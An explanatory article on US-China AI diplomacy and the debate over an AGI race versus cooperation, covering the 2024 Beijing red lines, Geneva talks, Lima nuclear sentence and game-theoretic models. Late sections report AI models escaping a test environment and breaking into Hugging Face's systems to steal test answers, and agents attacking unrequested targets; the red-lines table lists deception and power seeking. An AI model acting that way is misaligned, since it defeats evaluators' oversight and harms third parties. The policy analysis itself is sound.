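# US-China cooperation on AI risk as an alternative to an AGI race

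## The call for an AGI race and the talks held in 2024

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, politicians, scientists and officials have argued over how the two governments should deal with the most powerful AI systems that may be built. Some want the United States to build them first. Others want the two governments to agree on limits, because some of the dangers would affect both countries no matter which built the systems first.

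Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In an AGI race, each state tries to build one or the other before its rival does. People dispute whether China is in such a race. Track 1 diplomacy takes place between governments, and Track 2 diplomacy between scientists, business people or others outside government. Track 2 participants can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit a state to anything.

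Supporters of limits on AI point to three events of 2024: an unofficial (Track 2) meeting of scientists in Beijing in March, official (Track 1) talks in Geneva in May, and a sentence about nuclear weapons that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in November. Three days after the Lima agreement, an American commission called for a race to AGI.

### The commission's recommendation

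The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security, and Congress doesn't have to follow its recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which contains 32 recommendations. They listed this one first among the ten they considered most important.

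The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give goods that AI developers need a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that obliges suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of others. The plan gives few other details. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

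It is also unclear what the programme would be trying to build. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description is a demanding version of AGI, while the second is superintelligence or close to it, so it would be hard to tell when the programme had reached its goal. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day the report came out, pointed to the contradiction between the two descriptions.

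Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The evidence should be in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the relevant chapter of the commission's report, which contains plenty about Chinese ambition in AI generally. China's State Council adopted a plan in 2017 to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. By one estimate that the commission cites, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, before a new $47.5 billion fund. Government departments aimed to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. A sample of almost 2,000 Chinese army contracts from 2020 included 119 for AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance.

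None of this concerns AGI. Obsolete went through the whole report, nearly 800 pages, and found the term only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. According to the chapter, the United States also led in advanced chips, computing power and models as of 2024, and the chapter quotes Alibaba's chairman as saying that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. Obsolete added that the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 was only a little above ordinary market forecasts, which is low for a state expecting to transform the balance of power by then.

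Missing evidence in one report does not settle what Chinese leaders want, and Obsolete did not claim that China was staying out of the race. But later material also gives reason to doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Congressional testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and explicitly that their aim is not AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written by its staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its concern is that cheap open models deployed across China's factories will produce industrial data that American rivals lack, whether or not China has the best chips. That competition is serious, but it differs from the AGI race the commission asked Congress to fund.

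Kuiken's argument to Axios had less to do with Chinese intentions. He thought everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover, a view a country could hold even if its rival were making no progress.

### Beijing, March 2024: the scientists' red lines

On 10 and 11 March 2024, eight months before the commission reported, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement with the opposite aim. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series that began in England in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, hosted it. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Other signatories included former Chinese vice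 foreign minister Fu Ying, Tsinghua University dean Xue Lan, leaders of the Beijing Academy and some UK government officials. The newsletter's list of main signatories includes no serving American or Chinese government officials.

The signatories were concerned about misuse and about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe, and proposed five red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. The table below paraphrases the red lines from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and notes what a tester would still need to know.

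| Red line | What no AI system should do | What lacks a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human assistance is enough |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | How much influence is due |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | What counts as a substantial increase, and over what baseline |
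| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious, and for whom |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

The first line is the closest to a yes-or-no test, since an AI system either copied itself without permission or did not. The other four depend on adverbs and adjectives, such as "serious" in "serious financial losses". A loss of a million dollars could close a small hospital but would hardly affect a large bank. Even with an agreed sum, a tester can only observe whether the system broke into a practice network, and then has to estimate what the same skill would cost a real victim, which depends as much on the victim's defences as on the system. Two honest laboratories,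 one American and one Chinese, could therefore run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

The wording raises a second difficulty. Three of the lines concern what a system is *able* to do, which developers can in principle test before release, but the line on power seeking concerns what a system does, which may show only in use. The line on deception affects all the others, because a system that could reliably mislead its testers might pass every other test. The signatories knew they had written principles for which tests did not yet exist. They called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems did not cross the lines.

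For enforcement, they proposed that each country register AI models and training runs above an unspecified threshold of computing power or capability, so that its government would know what existed within its borders and could stop a dangerous model from spreading. National regulators would then adopt requirements aligned across countries. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met the common standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

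The threat of losing market access is the part that could compel compliance, and it would work best on companies that want to sell abroad. It was already losing force between the United States and China because the two sides had begun to close their markets to each other for other reasons. As the commission noted in its chapter on technology, OpenAI cut off Chinese access to its services in July 2024, and Washington had for some time used export controls, limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The threat would have more force in third countries, where American and Chinese firms compete for customers.

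On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Enthusiasm from unnamed officials is a modest result, but it shows that a Track 2 text reached Track 1 officials within a day. The proposal did not bind the officials or the companies, and the signatories could promise only their own efforts.

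The dialogues continued in Venice in September 2024, where the scientists proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they also asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that systems would not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a later dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Participants there discussed misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and again urged international cooperation.

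### Geneva, May 2024: the governments meet

The official talks arose separately, from a meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, where they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once in 2024, in Geneva on 14 May.

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included other officials from both and from the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries for foreign affairs, science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither delegation included anyone from a defence ministry or an army, so they could have promised little about weapons.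 The Department of Commerce administers export controls, the policy China most wanted to complain about.

The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own summary of the talks. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) describes the discussion as candid and constructive, stresses "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and records American concern over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without giving an example. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated from a foreign ministry blog, also describes a constructive exchange. Chinese officials called for the United Nations to lead AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and pressure" in the field.

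Each government published its own grievance and left out the other's. The Chinese text does not mention misuse, and the American text does not mention export controls. The texts agree only that AI brings both benefits and risks and that the two sides should keep to what their presidents had agreed. Neither text gives a date for a second round or mentions nuclear weapons. The translator at Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus, with no agreement or material outcome.

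That was roughly what the participants had expected. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Manoj Harjani noted that mid-level officials had come with no expectation of tangible results, and he valued the meeting as a precedent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva talks had produced no significant results, but maintained that the two sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work. Neither readout lists those areas, so outsiders cannot confirm his account.

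### Lima, November 2024: one sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...".

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence as the American readout, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. This first Chinese readout omits the American text's point about the need to address the risks of AI systems. It also omits a separate sentence on military AI, in which the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". Less than four hours later, the ministry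 posted a longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points. Comparing only the first pair of readouts would wrongly suggest that China kept its distance from the sentence on military AI.

The Lima agreement consists of matching sentences in separate summaries. It is a political affirmation that creates no treaty obligation and includes no means of checking compliance. When asked that day whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who was about to succeed Biden, would carry it out, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not" (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). Trump and Xi did return to AI in their own meetings in 2026.

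Even this limited agreement was hard to reach. The United States had committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. Sullivan had once hoped for more than a bilateral agreement. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported a speech in which he announced that the White House would seek a global accord on keeping a human in the loop. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make a clear commitment to human control as well, and Chinese officials gave no public reply. At the Lima briefing a reporter recalled that China had since refused to sign a text in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute this and said only that the agreement had not existed at the time of the Woodside meeting and now did.

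Sullivan explained more fully in his 2026 article why the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation". Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, he wrote, and agreeing would visibly set China apart from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. He takes the outcome as proof that the two countries can manage risks while they compete, though he was in charge of the policy and has reason to value what it achieved.

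The promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands took a year, though it only asked both states to affirm what they already did. China's top military body already keeps tight control of its nuclear weapons, as the commission observed, and the nuclear scholar Tong Zhao has found that China's policy community favours keeping humans in the loop. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that either state would hand the decision to a machine. A promise to hold back a powerful AI system, or to let foreigners inspect one, therefore looks a long way off, though perhaps not quite as far as the year's delay suggests. The obstacle over Russia was specific to nuclear diplomacy and might not arise in talks about, say, terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

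One part of the commission's case was out of date by the time its report came out. The commission had finished its text on 11 October 2024, citing China's silence on the May appeal as a sign that Beijing shuns commitments on military AI. Xi then made the commitment in Lima, before the report was published. The commission's broader complaint, that China will not firmly limit its military uses of AI, holds up better because the Lima commitment covers so little.

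The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, the last human step in a long sequence. It leaves out early warning, in which sensors pick up signals and people or software classify them as an attack or a false alarm. It also leaves out decision support, the software that helps commanders and their staff judge a situation, prepare options, and choose one. Suppose one AI program reads satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and a second ranks the possible responses. The president has minutes to decide, sees what the software presents, and gives the order. Both governments would have kept the commitment because a human made the decision, but a software error may still have started a nuclear war.

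The commission reported that China is studying AI decision support to speed up command decisions, and that experts in both countries fear such systems could rush leaders through a crisis or be compromised by data that an adversary has deliberately corrupted. Chinese military experts also see AI as useful for tracking an enemy's submarines and land-based nuclear forces. Tracking doesn't involve AI in launch decisions, but a state that believes its rival can find its missiles has a reason to fire them early, which makes any false alarm more dangerous.

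The companion sentence on military AI is broad enough to cover all these uses, but "prudent and responsible" leaves each army to judge its own conduct. The word "AGI" appears in neither government's account of Geneva or Lima. The scientists had come to Beijing because of loss of control, but on that subject the two governments agreed in 2024 only that AI systems carry risks and that these risks should be addressed.

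## The case that cooperation beats racing

A month after the commission called for a race, Katzke and Futerman (2024) published *The Manhattan Trap*, a detailed argument against one. They accept what supporters of a race believe about superintelligence, and argue that if those beliefs are true, racing is a mistake even for the country that does it.

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage so decisive that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer deter that owner. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A crash programme would not be worthwhile without such an advantage, and there would be no rival to outrun if other governments did not recognise it or put survival first. From these assumptions, they derive three dangers: war, loss of control, and the concentration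 of power at home.

### The three dangers

A race could lead to war before anyone finished building superintelligence. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would cancel out their nuclear weapons, they would have reason to stop the project while they still could. They might use cyberattacks, or strike data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would not respond with an all-out nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal the research, but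 preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose a race but are less sure that one would lead to preventive war. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a rival's AI that was visibly and rapidly improving itself might alarm leaders as much as the missiles did.

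Loss of control is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that the racers' own assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would also have to improve very quickly to give one state a decisive advantage, because otherwise rivals would catch up or interfere. Developers would then rely on control methods they had tested only on much weaker systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

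The third danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. A coup would become much easier, and a project run quickly and in secret would have had little public oversight. Supporters of a race usually say they want to protect democracy from authoritarian rule, but winning the race could lead to authoritarian rule in the United States.

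It is less clear that the threat to democracy would change what governments do. In Katzke and Futerman's model, states want to survive, but a state can survive the loss of its democracy. A US president might welcome the extra power. Chinese leaders have no competitive elections to lose, although they might well fear a company or military faction that controlled AGI. War and loss of control over AI threaten both governments more directly.

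### How much trust restraint requires

A race could be bad for both countries and still be unavoidable. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of a race create a trust dilemma instead, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

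In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how much the United States would need to trust China before holding back. Let p be the chance, in Washington's view, that China holds back. American restraint is then worth 10p on average, since its payoff is 10 if China holds back and 0 if China races. Racing has a payoff of 2 if China holds back and 1 if China races, so it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 10p exceeds 1 + p, which means when p exceeds 1/9. On these numbers, the United States should hold back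 even if it thinks China will probably race, as long as p is above that threshold.

That result depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. The table below changes that value and keeps the other payoffs the same.

| Value of racing alone | Restraint pays if p exceeds | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's figure) | 1/9 | Trust dilemma |
| 6 | 1/5 | Trust dilemma |
| 9 | 1/2 | Trust dilemma |
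| Above 10 | No p is high enough | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the table, the necessary confidence rises from 1/9 until no amount of trust is enough, because a lone win becomes more attractive compared with joint restraint. The gap between joint restraint and a mutual race is 9 in every row, so Katzke and Futerman's claim that the necessary confidence falls as this gap widens isn't true in general. Most of the dispute over racing is about how much a lone win is worth. Someone who expects it to bring lasting and safe American dominance will value it above 10, while someone who expects it to end in war or loss of control will put it near 2.

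Katzke and Futerman also give an example that makes their own position harder to defend. Suppose the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own, whether China loses control or gains dominance. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government that thinks this way will build, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

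On the earlier scale, joint restraint is still worth 10 and being left behind 0. But building is now worth 9 whatever China does, because the United States is about to finish first and expects to keep control nine times out of ten. If p is the probability that China also holds back, restraint is the better choice only when 10p exceeds 9, so the United States would need to be more than 90% sure that China will hold back. In the payoff table it needed to be only 11% sure, because a mutual race was almost as bad as being left behind. A country with a long lead and trust in its engineers will therefore demand far more reassurance than one in a close race.

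The example leaves out war and the concentration of power. If those added 8 percentage points to the risk of disaster, building would carry an 18% risk, and an agreement would only have to bring the 20% risk from China below that. If they added more than 10 points, the United States should hold back even without an agreement. Nobody can reliably estimate any of these figures, and small changes in them reverse the advice.

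### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the payoffs from a few quantities. In their model, two countries are developing AGI, and one of them is certain to reach it first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or war.

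A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, which has the same order of preferences as a trust dilemma.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared harm from racing is 10, both countries race. If it is 40, each prefers restraint when it is more than 60% confident that the other will hold back too. That threshold is the gain divided by the harm, or 24/40.

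Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are a special case of RAND's model, with a gain of 1 and a shared loss of 9. The two papers agree on the logic but differ over how large the danger is compared with the gain. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour acceleration until governments have ways to coordinate and a common understanding of the risks.

Two simplifications in the RAND model affect the comparison. It treats restraint as building AGI more carefully, whereas Katzke and Futerman want states not to build superintelligence at all. It also assumes that the danger, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model, once China has accelerated, the United States adds no danger by joining in, which makes joining look better than it may be. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If the added danger to the second country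 outweighed its gain from racing, it would do better to stay cautious even after its rival had accelerated.

Their model also assumes that both governments see the risks the same way. If Washington puts the cost at 10 in the example above and Beijing puts it at 40, Washington will accelerate regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing will expect this and accelerate too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough. Meetings such as the scientists' dialogue in Beijing have some value because both sides examine the same risks there.

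In a second version of the model, the countries choose their pace over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until then, they collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Cooperation can survive even when the first-mover gain exceeds c, provided that joint caution brings better returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. The required advantage grows as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in a given round. With a gain of 24 and a cost c of 10, the advantage per round must exceed about 1.6 if that chance is 10%, 14 if it is 50%, and 126 if it is 90%. Cooperation will therefore be hardest to secure if governments wait to negotiate until AGI looks imminent.

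A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. It adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Doubts that the winner could dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much a state would gain by winning the race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, but each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. When they also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may be unable to dominate the loser, racing is no longer better than restraint if the other state also holds back.

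Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reason for doubting the benefits of racing is that dominance may require a very long lead. A state with the most advanced AI might overwhelm a rival fifteen generations behind but fail against one that was a single generation behind. Long leads are hard to keep, because catching up is usually easier than pushing ahead, and a rival can steal a finished model. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level means withstanding the most determined state attackers. A rival that couldn't steal the model might still sabotage the project. If AI began improving itself so fast that one state pulled far ahead, that state would also be more likely to lose control of it.

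Rendall and colleagues don't consider any of this conclusive, since AI may also help companies defend themselves. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But they also compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is fair, nobody should be confident that dominance is impossible either.

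Doubts about dominance also weaken part of the case for cooperation, because the loser would have less reason to start a war if the winner couldn't dominate it. Katzke and Futerman can reply that racing is too dangerous if superintelligence brings dominance and unnecessary if it doesn't. Their reply leaves out an advantage that is large but limited, say in espionage and weapons design, which could be worth having without frightening a rival into war. In that case the argument for restraint rests mostly on the risk of losing control of the AI.

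Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum finally raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and perhaps the chance of war. The game becomes a trust dilemma only with this change. A sceptic could fairly object that the change assumes cooperation would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

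### Forms that cooperation could take

Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects. They argue that these projects would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, so stopping them would cost the economy little, and that checks on compliance would not have to be perfect.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a country would lose much more by giving up frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, than by giving up missiles. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the medicines and scientific discoveries it could produce. They conclude that neither the US nor China would agree to this and suggest that the two build the technology together.

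Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the leader in a race could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. But it could share an inferior version and keep the best for itself. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that is better than any other in the world. It might be formed by merging the staff and intellectual property of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as its rival would still be far ahead.

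The proposal's one real strength is that neither country would gain a lead by walking out, because both would leave with the same model and similar computing power. But either government could still cheat by using what its researchers learned at the laboratory in a secret project at home, and ruling that out would require much the same inspections as a treaty. An equal split of computing power would also require the United States to give up the advantage in chips that its export controls are meant to protect. A joint laboratory would have no rival forcing it to hurry, but it would still be building a system that its makers might not be able to control.

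Rendall and colleagues make a more modest proposal to share research on making AI safe. They doubt that limits on superintelligence could last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. Safety research is easier to share because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share AI safety methods without first negotiating a treaty. Sharing them would make a race less dangerous but wouldn't stop one.

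### Pacing the Frontier

Until 2026, most of the people making this case were academics and researchers outside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324 on his weblog. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

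Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces an open letter from frontier lab employees. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development deliberately.

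The letter's request is narrower than Katzke and Futerman's. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories don't ask any company to slow down now. The letter also doesn't name China or propose a treaty. Some signatories went further in their own statements. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

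The signatories are also a small share of the workforce. According to a first-day tally that Mowshowitz quotes, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined had signed, and almost 10% at Anthropic. None of the prominent signatories he lists works for a Chinese company. Still, they include people who would lose money and prestige from a slowdown. They also had a recent reason for alarm, because shortly before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

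Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter is also compatible with a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each company would slow down once it was confident that the others had, so a reliable way of checking might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still prefer to keep going while the others slowed, so an agreement would also need penalties large enough to change that preference.

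## The case for staying ahead of China

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China agree that superintelligence would be dangerous, but think it would be worse to let China build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Amodei made a related one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and the Trump administration took up parts of it in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). Put together, the case has four premises:

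1. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others.
2. An authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one.
3. China will press on whatever the United States does.
4. A lead buys time to make AI safe and strengthens the American hand in negotiations.

Someone could believe that a Chinese victory in the AGI race would be a disaster and still want an agreement with China. The dispute over cooperation is therefore mostly about whether China would stop racing and what the US could gain from a lead.

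### What the winner could do

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He compared this to the advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with better sensors and precision weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. AI might fit decades of weapons research into a few years, so even a short lead in superintelligence could produce a military gap that large. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries would rather join than compete.

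The action plan describes a different sort of race. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Countries can succeed in that race to different degrees, as they can in trade, so the plan's argument gives less reason to gamble on safety than Aschenbrenner's does.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Amodei worries about AI-driven drones, but a better model does not supply the minerals, components or assembly lines to make them. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also disputes the assumption that new AI capabilities would spread almost at once. These are good objections to treating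 a few months' lead in today's models as a military advantage. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence to speed up industry as well. Even then, building factories would take time that a rival could use.

The second premise rests partly on a fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. A ruler whose army and police were machines would not have to worry about them refusing orders. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. In a September 2026 passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei also wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing".

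His own essay makes that hard to accept. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a warning to every company, and acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders probably expect an uncontrollable model to come from an American company under pressure from competitors and investors. The winner's political system also matters only if the winner keeps control of its AI. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but assumes when discussing China that it would obey the state that owned it.

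### How Amodei's position changed

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to build powerful AI quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted them to slow down. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because progress had accelerated since the summer, as AI did more of the work of building its successors, and because a group of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

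Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of inside access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But Bauschard reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling.

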